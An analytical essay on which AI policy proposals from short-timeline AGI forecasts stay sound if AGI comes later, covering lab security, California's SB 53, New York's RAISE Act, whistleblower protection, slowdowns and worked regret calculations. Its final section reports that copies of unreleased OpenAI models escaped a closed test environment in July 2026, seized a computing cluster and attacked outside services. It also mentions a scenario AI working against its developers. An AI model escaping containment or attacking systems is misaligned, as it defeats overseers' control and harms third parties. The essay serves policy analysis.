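# Which short-timeline AI policy proposals remain sound if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later

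## The early forecasts, what their authors asked for, and where the dates stand now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people do. In 2024 and 2025, several widely read forecasts put its arrival in the late 2020s. Based on those dates, the forecasters and their allies proposed disclosure rules for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, military-grade security at the laboratories, limits on chip exports, a slowdown, and even an AGI project run by the US government. Some of these would be worth having whenever AGI came. Others are worthwhile only if it comes soon, and a government that adopted them early would bear their burdens every year until AGI arrived.

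Sorting the proposals starts with separating what the forecasters expected from what they asked for. These are easy to confuse because one of the two best-known forecasts is a story that includes many events its authors would not want to happen.

### Two forecasts of AGI around 2027

*Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, extends trends in the computing power behind the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms, counting each tenfold increase. In a later essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency alone grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold. He projects AGI around 2027 by extending these trends and adding the changes that would turn a chatbot into an agent able to do a remote worker's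 job. AI would then take over AI research and speed up its own development. Aschenbrenner expects this "intelligence explosion" to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every mental task, by 2030. Kannegieter (2024) objected within two months that the claim of imminence rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

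The other forecast came in April 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI to speed up its research, by 50% in early 2026 and by far more after that. It has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. China steals one of its models, leaving OpenBrain only two months ahead when its researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

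*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely, a weaker claim than the title suggests, and in November 2025 they added a note to make this clear. At the launch, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for style, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed. The members with medians in the early 2030s therefore gave at least even odds, at publication, to arrival in the 2030s or later.

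### Recommendations, predictions and plot

Aschenbrenner's plainest demand is for lab security. *Lock Down the Labs* calls for data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, security clearances and constant monitoring for researchers, sign-off by several people before any code runs, and regular test break-ins by the National Security Agency. He thinks companies cannot manage this without the government. In mid-2024 he wrote that without better security, American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He argued that because protecting a finished model takes years of preparation, a crash effort had to begin at once if AGI was three or four years away.

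In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner mostly praises the restrictions the United States had already placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China, calling them far-sighted. He also asks that companies build their largest computing clusters at home rather than in dictatorships. Anthropic, a leading AI company, took a similar position in 2026, when it said the controls had been very successful and asked Washington to defend the American lead.

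His government project is harder to classify. In *The Project* Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, and says his main claim is descriptive. Yet he also calls it the only sane option and says earlier would be better, so it is effectively a recommendation. It need not be nationalization in the strict sense. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture into which the labs merge more or less voluntarily. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, which is stronger than what Aschenbrenner wrote. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explicitly urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in a 2024 report quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized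 AGI Project* (2025).

Aschenbrenner briefly concedes in *The Project* that regulation may be the right answer in worlds where AI develops more slowly. He rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, and he doubts that safety standards pushed through a bureaucracy could keep up. So his case for a government project over ordinary regulation depends on how fast AI develops. Even if AGI arrives in 2036, later than he forecast, a year of such rapid change might still follow, and much of his argument would then hold.

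He also leaves room for a short slowdown, perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which would use up some of America's lead. He thinks hopes for a safety treaty with China are fanciful, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months.

Readers may mistake the plot of *AI 2027* for policy recommendations. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the ending is not a recommendation, that they do not endorse many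 of the choices in either branch, and that their real proposals would be quite different. They did say that slowing down was a better choice than racing.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast in August 2026 (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team wrote the good ending to see what success would look like if they assumed it. They tried for some time to write one that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not come up with one whose geopolitics they believed, and in the version they published, humanity gets luckier than it should.

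For a taste of their actual views, the authors pointed readers to an op-ed. Kokotajlo had written one with Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, which appeared as TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) a few weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode with both men, covers the four requirements they wanted to place on the developers of the most advanced models. These are modest next to anything in the scenario. Others were soon asking for much the same: Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. (Whistleblowing is in the story as well. A leaked memo is what brings the government in. The leak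 is plot; legal protection for the person who leaks is a proposal.)

The AI Futures Project made its fuller recommendation in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it now proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more openness from the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power this way is nearly the opposite of handing five companies' computers to a sixth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander presents the new scenario as a road map, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction.

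### How the definition moves the date

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it in much the same way as above, as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner's threshold is an AI that can act as a drop-in remote worker. The term "transformative AI" refers instead to effects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), takes it to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AGI could exist for a while before it met that definition.

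These forecasts, most of which Ord gathered, run from the earliest to the latest:

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Anthropic (2026) | Transformative AI | By 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
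| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord (2026) | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |

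The last two rows show the effect of wording best because they come from a single survey. The researchers surveyed put 69 years between machines being able to do every task better than people and machines actually doing all the work in the economy. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

Still, definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They put the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-trend models in the 2030s, and note that some heads of leading labs say one to four years. The survey deserves the least weight of anything in the table, because it is three years old and the previous survey's median date for the same question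 was 13 years later.

Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year for the AI to arrive, is 2028, though he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median, the year by which he thinks the chance reaches one half, is 2030. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided, since the AI cannot arrive in the past but might take decades. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

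Ord divides the same distribution by American presidential term, which is perhaps how a policymaker should look at it. Kokotajlo gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. So even Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent believers in short timelines, sees a 37% chance that AI of this kind will not exist when the next term ends in January 2033. Ord, whose median is eight years later, still gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Neither man could responsibly plan for a single date, though they disagree about the odds.

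Nor do the dates stand still. The AI Futures Project pushed its own back in 2025 and pulled them forward again in 2026.

### How far AI had come by December 2026

By December 2026 AI agents could finish some jobs that take skilled people days. OpenAI reports that these now include some research tasks, and that AI is speeding up parts of the work of building the next generation of models. It says this is not yet recursive self-improvement, the closed loop in which AI improves AI without people. Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the threshold used. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best systems already qualified. He would set a higher threshold, but grants that the point is debatable.

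The early forecasts have been neither refuted nor confirmed. *AI 2027* puts its first big milestone, the superhuman coder, in March 2027. The scenario has done rather well so far, and Alexander credits it with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Dubach scored Aschenbrenner's forecasts in 2026 and found that the technical ones had largely held up but most of the political ones had not come true. The obvious example is the government project, although Aschenbrenner's date for it has not quite passed.

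### Two ways AGI could come late

AGI could arrive in the 2030s or later because the work turns out to be hard, whether because returns to computing power fall, money runs short, or some missing piece takes a decade to find. It could also arrive late because governments decide to hold it back. These two kinds of delay would test a policy in different ways.

If progress is slow, a measure that a government adopted in 2026 will be in force for ten years without the AGI it was meant for. Its costs will add up, the people who drafted it will move on, and conditions will change, so the measure risks being wasteful and then neglected. Ord points out that 2035 falls two presidential terms after the current one, that different companies may be leading by then, and that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. A rule that fits the companies and techniques of 2026 too closely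 will be a poor fit by 2035, even if it was sensible at the start.

Policies would face different conditions if governments delayed superintelligence deliberately. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's new scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, economic growth would still roughly double every year. Very capable systems would be everywhere throughout the 2030s, and at least some companies and governments would presumably believe they could build something much stronger by breaking the rules. Testing and inspection would be in daily use. The test for a policy in this scenario is whether it can hold for ten years against people with a strong reason to cheat. The main drawback is losing any good that stronger AI would have done sooner.

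Some measures would work well in one of these worlds and badly in the other. On-site inspection of data centers, for example, is nearly pointless if nobody can build anything dangerous, but a delay could hardly work without it. It would also be hard to tell from the date alone which world we were in. If 2035 comes without superintelligence, critics will say the warnings were wrong, while defenders will credit the rules. Settling this would take evidence about what the labs could have built, which is one reason to judge a proposal on more than whether its forecast came true.

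## How to tell whether a measure is sound whatever the arrival date

A policy based on a mistaken forecast can still be worth having. A family that wrongly expects its house to burn down this year is right to buy a smoke detector, but not to move into a hotel. The two precautions differ in how much they cost for each month without a fire.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew much the same distinction for AI policy in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), an issue of his newsletter. He had come to think powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about policies that would be worthwhile only if it did. Until then he had argued for what he called "no regret" actions: independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading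 labs. He thought all of these would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

He then listed actions that a government would probably regret if AI came late. Extreme lab security would slow research and make employees miserable, and the labs might eventually abandon it. Mandatory testing by outsiders before each release would add friction and could provoke a backlash like the one over SB 1047. Loud public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might lead officials to ignore later warnings if the misuse never happened.

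Lab security is on both lists, so sorting proposals by topic won't work. How far each measure goes also matters. Clark wrote that the cheap list would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, so he wasn't telling governments to stop there. He gave no figures for the cost of mandatory testing, which his own company would have had to pay.

### Four kinds of measure

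A no-regret measure has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks whenever AGI arrives. This standard is demanding because the measure must be worthwhile even if AGI arrives in 2060. A robust measure only has to do reasonably well across the plausible dates, and its drawbacks may slightly outweigh its benefits for some of them. A timeline-contingent measure is worth adopting only if AGI arrives within a certain period. That period can be late. Sarma and colleagues point out, for example, that waiting for job losses before helping workers relies on long timelines.

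An option-preserving measure is valuable for what it lets a government do later. The other three categories describe how a measure's value varies with the arrival date, so they can overlap with this one. A slowdown, for instance, can be both option-preserving and timeline-contingent. In the economic model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), restraint today preserves the option to halt later if people learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. But people in the model also learn by building, so restraint leaves them with less knowledge and fewer products. The paper grants that an early halt looks premature in hindsight, because stronger AI systems have so far done no significant harm and making them has taught people a great deal.

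Economists define an option more strictly than most policy writers do. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, explains that a firm should usually want more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment, because the ability to wait is itself an asset. Deciding in stages creates a real option only if there is also a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make when the time comes. For example, an excellent AI testing office gives a government good information, but not much of an option if the government has no legal power to stop a dangerous release.

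Irreversibility can also be a reason either to regulate early or to wait. *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher: when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to change course has extra value. Supporters of regulation can apply this to superintelligence, which may be impossible to undo. Dean Ball applies it to regulation, arguing in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the wrong rules, adopted too early, could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He urges this caution even though he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. Deciding whether to regulate now therefore requires comparing how hard each mistake would be to reverse.

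### Which proposals pass the published tests

Sarma and colleagues put government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI capabilities and forums for international coordination in the robust group. They think these would remain useful even if a different kind of AI replaced today's, because they are institutional capacities that don't depend on one technology. They put aggressive near-term safety requirements in the timeline-contingent group but never say how strict a requirement must be to count as aggressive, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

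They would also time policies differently by subject. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses if the programs already exist. Security measures should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, though the RAND team doubts that capability milestones can trigger them automatically.

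The case for assuming short timelines rests on what Sarma and colleagues call the asymmetry of costs. They write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s has merely acquired its testing labs and experts early. Preparing too much therefore seems a far smaller mistake than preparing too little.

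Premature regulation burdens start-ups more than rich incumbents, obstructs open-source developers, and hampers defensive uses of AI. It may also discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never happened. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Treating a small chance of catastrophe as enough reason for a precaution would also justify almost any precaution.

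The two sides disagree mostly because one pictures overpreparation as a well-staffed testing office and the other as a heavy regulatory regime. Both can be right, because the argument that underpreparing is worse than overpreparing is strong for cheap measures and weakens as the cost of maintaining them rises. Sarma and colleagues take a position close to this, recommending actions that do reasonably well in several futures. But language models wrote most of their text under the researchers' direction, and the chapter has no cost estimates for either side.

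The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank, published a more specific test in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP found real evidence that AI is taking over more of that research, but much less on how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It proposed that near-term policies meet five criteria:

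1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They do not systematically put more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They do not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

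Only the low-cost criterion directly addresses the possibility that the forecast is wrong, and it is strict. A measure that is worthwhile even if the danger never comes should normally be worthwhile if the danger comes in 2040. The other criteria matter more as the wait gets longer, because lost uses of AI add up every year, a cautious company may fall further behind, and several administrations will hold any power that stays in law for 15 years. IFP concluded that all 23 of its own recommendations, from transparency rules to tighter chip controls, meet the criteria. It is doubtful that the chip controls do, since Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks they may well have backfired by 2035.

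IFP wants less regulation now than many safety advocates do, but it also wants to prepare for pacing AI development. Under its proposal, if automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the government would encourage companies to shift people and computing power to safety work and to spreading the use of AI they already had.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take the idea of preparation much further. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid overregulation for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

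1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay listed five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The published version omits this assumption, so people who expect the risks to outweigh the benefits can also accept its premises.

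The radical part of Winter and Bullock's argument is that it sets almost no limit on how much money and political capital governments should spend on this. Even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, they argue, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay it a thousand times over. This reasoning looks as if it could justify any precaution. They limit it by treating slower innovation as a serious harm and the use of public money as a trivial one. The limit helps, provided that governments can tell in advance which measures will slow innovation. But political capital is scarcer than they allow. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

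Their assumption about lead times is the strongest reason for acting before the date is known. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing cannot wait until the date is certain, and Ord thinks it is very unlikely to be certain until the events are upon us. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends that companies respond to the uncertainty with an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could put in place if AGI came before 2030.

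Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would become redundant if AI progress stalled permanently. They also take seriously the objections that a regulator will look for reasons to use its powers and that a government will turn new powers on its enemies, so they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise the new authorities won't be abused. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more opportunities there will be for abuse, and this harm will not appear in any budget.

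### A worked example

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2, 10 or 20 years and a government is choosing among three measures. The numbers are invented and could be in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

- A standing measure, such as a testing office, is worth 20 when AGI arrives and costs 1 a year until then.
- An immediate slowdown is worth 100 and costs 20 a year, starting today.
- A triggered slowdown begins only when AI reaches a specified capability. It costs 1 a year to keep ready and 40 once used. It is worth 100 if it works, but has only a 70% chance of working, so its average benefit is 70.

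Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives the following:

| Measure | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 20 years | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standing measure | 18 | 10 | 0 | 42 |
| Immediate slowdown | 60 | −100 | −300 | 310 |
| Triggered slowdown | 28 | 20 | 10 | 32 |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines regret as the payoff of the best available action, given how the world turns out, minus the payoff of the action taken. If AGI arrives in 2 years, the immediate slowdown has the best payoff, 60, so the triggered slowdown has a regret of 60 − 28 = 32. If AGI takes 20 years, the triggered slowdown has the best payoff, 10, so the immediate slowdown has a regret of 10 − (−300) = 310.

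The minimax-regret rule selects the triggered slowdown because its largest regret is smaller than any other measure's. Climate economists also use this rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as less conservative than the maximin rule, which selects the measure with the best worst case. The maximin rule also selects the triggered slowdown here.

A government that is willing to put probabilities on the dates can compare averages instead. If AGI arrives in either 2 or 10 years, and p is the probability of the earlier date, the immediate slowdown is worth 60p − 100(1 − p) on average and the triggered slowdown 28p + 20(1 − p). The immediate slowdown is better only if p is above about 79%, or about 91% if the later date is 20 years away instead of 10. Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term, which has about two years left, is far below both thresholds,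 so on these payoffs even someone with his forecast should prefer the triggered slowdown.

But the ranking depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the trigger had a 60% chance of working, the triggered slowdown would be worth as much as the standing measure at every date, and below 60% it would be worth less. The value assigned to a slowdown matters even more, and people who think one could prevent human extinction would put its benefit far above 100. At 1,000, the immediate slowdown nets 960, 800 and 600 across the three dates, against 658, 650 and 640 for the triggered one. The immediate slowdown's largest regret is then 40, against 302 for the triggered one, because a 30% chance that the trigger fails now means an expected loss of 300.

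With a benefit of 100, slowing down today is better than waiting for the trigger only if AGI is less than about 3.7 years away. With a benefit of 1,000, the cutoff rises to about 18 years. So two people with the same forecast can disagree about slowing down today because they disagree about how much good a slowdown would do.

The example's biggest omission is that a slowdown itself delays AGI. If it stretches a 2-year wait to 4 years, the government pays 80 instead of 40, and the immediate slowdown nets only 20, less than the triggered one. But the extra two years may be the purpose of the slowdown, in which case the benefit should depend on how long it lasts and what safety researchers do with the time, instead of being fixed at 100.

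The example also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, that nobody learns anything while waiting, and that other countries do not respond. It treats the measures as alternatives, though a government could both run a testing office and keep a slowdown ready. The office might make the trigger more likely to work.

### Does action now count for more if AGI comes soon?

So far each date has counted in proportion to its probability. Some people in AI safety think early dates deserve extra weight because the same amount of work would do more good if AGI came soon. A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier gives two reasons, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them will make more difference. They can also target their work better, since they probably know which companies, techniques and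 politicians will be involved.

The post starts from Greenblatt's rough view that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI lies before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. It then gives the period before 2029 triple weight and the period after 2036 one-third weight. After rescaling, the share before 2029 rises to 44% and the share after 2036 falls to 13%. The multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be totally wrong.

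Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Delaney attributes to Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor in *What timelines to act on*, takes the opposite side. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. A longer wait gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor add that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Extreme concentration of power seems more likely to them if AGI comes very soon, while authoritarian countries may have more influence if it comes very late.

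Taylor and MacAskill each estimated that value separately, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. Taylor's figures were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's figures are three to five times MacAskill's, but both put 2035 highest, above 2027 by 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by that much more in that world. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start today may meet this condition, but that funders should probably focus closer to 2035. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, they tentatively favor even later dates.

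These estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their reply still shows that no single multiplier applies to everyone. Delaney similarly suggests that people at AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on how likely each is.

The leverage argument is weaker for laws than for careers. It concerns where to spend scarce effort, but a law's carrying cost falls on the whole economy, however neglected AI safety is. Tripling the weight of the 2-year case in the worked example would lower the threshold for an immediate slowdown from 79% to about 56%. But it would also treat a unit of cost in the 10-year case as a third as important as the same cost in the 2-year case, and the small number of people working on AI safety today doesn't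 justify that.

Researchers who focus on early AGI can easily change projects if it fails to appear, while years lost by starting late can't be recovered. Supporters can use this to argue for an early focus, but the argument is weaker for legislation because, as Winter and Bullock note, regulatory regimes are often harder to change than people expect. Ord advises governments to hedge more against early arrival by shifting some effort toward it without committing everything to it. Slow projects can still be worthwhile after this shift, since on Ord's odds a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value.

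### Is any measure strictly no-regret?

A no-regret measure, in the decision theorist's sense, would have to be the best available choice at every possible date. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* calls situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting". Usually logic can only rule out dominated choices. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines a choice as weakly dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. In the example, the triggered slowdown dominates the standing measure if the government can adopt only one of them. Neither slowdown dominates the other, so the government still has to choose between them.

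The looser policy sense requires only that benefits exceed costs at every arrival date. Even the testing office doesn't meet it, since the office breaks even if AGI arrives in 20 years and loses money if AGI arrives later. Any measure that costs money every year and brings benefits only when AGI arrives will also fail if AGI arrives late enough.

Waiting longer for AGI doesn't make a measure less worthwhile if the measure does enough good each year to cover that year's cost. Let B be its value when AGI arrives, b its yearly benefit before then, and c its yearly cost. If AGI arrives after T years, the measure's total value is B + (b − c)T, which never falls below B as long as b is at least as large as c. In practice, a measure passes this test if it would be worth this year's cost with the AI that already exists. Better statistics on how AI is changing the economy might well pass.

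A measure can also fail because AGI arrives too early. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. For example, a testing program that takes five years to build would do little good if AGI arrived in two years.

Whether a measure is sound also depends on what people want. Clark counted investment in chip factories and power plants as no-regret, and Sarma and colleagues want support for AI innovation to continue whatever the timelines. Both would probably bring ordinary economic benefits for decades, but they may also bring AGI sooner, which anyone who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast would regret.

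Strictly speaking, then, probably no measure is sound whatever the arrival date. Some come close because they would do little harm at worst. One example is legal protection for employees who report dangers. The main drawback Winter and Bullock expect is a slight rise in frivolous lawsuits from disgruntled former staff.

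## Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection and disclosure rules appear to cost little, but they could still be useless. If AGI is decades away, whether they would be worth their yearly cost depends on details such as whether a company must report a failure that hurt nobody.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026, and its heavier duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect their models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in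 property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

These are the main duties in SB 53, with the work each involves in an ordinary year:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Work in an ordinary year | Use if AGI is ten or more years off |
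|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | One review, plus an explanation of any major change within 30 days | Promises that outsiders can compare with conduct |
| Report on each new model | The public | One per release | A dated record of tests and results |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Four | Some official knowledge of unreleased systems |
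| Incident report | The same office within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | None, unless something goes wrong | Evidence of how AI fails |
| Whistleblower protection | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers | A notice to staff and an anonymous reporting channel | A check on everything above |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives companies less time to report incidents (72 hours in most cases) and has no whistleblower protection.

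Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act would require published frameworks, confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also replace state rules on the same subjects. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that six House members from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that it went to two committees. Other AI bills had got further, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which dates from May 2025.

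### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with either state law. The extra work is probably modest, since the major developers were writing safety frameworks before California required them. SB 53 also accepts the system cards (technical descriptions) that companies usually publish with new models.

As an invented example, suppose complying with the rules takes ten full-time employees per company, at $400,000 each a year. That would cost each company $4 million a year, and five companies would together spend $20 million a year, or $200 million over a decade. If the rules lowered the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident by two percentage points, they would pay for themselves every year, whenever AGI arrives. That is a large reduction to expect from a reporting rule, so some of the value would probably have to come from the information itself.

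Critics of such rules object that compliance costs favor large firms. On the invented figures, compliance costs of $4 million are 0.8% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.02% for a company with $20 billion. California requires much less of smaller developers, which must report incidents and publish a short description of each new model. The FRONTIER Act would apply its basic reporting duties to anyone who trains a large enough model, but its heavier duties, such as yearly outside audits, would depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI development. These lighter duties for smaller firms largely answer the objection for now. But over ten years, inflation and cheaper computing will push more firms over fixed thresholds unless someone raises them.

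### Evidence for later rules

When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that legislators have a poor basis for choosing strict rules, because little is known outside the AI companies, the science of testing AI is immature, and the industry has no settled habit of openness. But some harms may be irreversible, so legislators can't wait for the damage and learn from it. The report recommends "evidence-generating" policies: publication requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for collecting reports of harm. Later rules could use the evidence these policies produce, and legislators could change a threshold, or replace the measure behind it, as they learned more.

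This argument gets stronger the longer AGI takes. If AGI arrives in two years, a legislature may see only one or two rounds of reports before it has to act, whereas in ten years it has time to collect evidence, pass a rule, find out that it works badly and fix it. The reports can also be useful without new legislation because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, existing regulators may already have the power to deal with problems the reports uncover.

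In its findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 sets no common standard. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Ten years of such explanations would show how company policies had changed, but they would be much less useful for measuring how fast AI had improved, because each company could use its own tests and change them whenever it liked.

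There is little practical experience with the state laws so far. IFP reports that several companies have issued frameworks to comply with them, but California's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Those summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and because so few companies are covered, they may contain little detail.

### The incident that the state laws missed

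In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IFP concluded that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The public found out anyway, because Hugging Face reported the attack and OpenAI published its own account five days later. The next victim may be less willing to report an attack, or there may be no outside victim to notice one.

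The gap comes from California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must report deception by a model even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but to meet opponents' concerns, its supporters limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, as the Assembly committee recorded in September 2025. Ten months later, OpenAI's models did the sort of thing that this change had removed from the reporting requirement.

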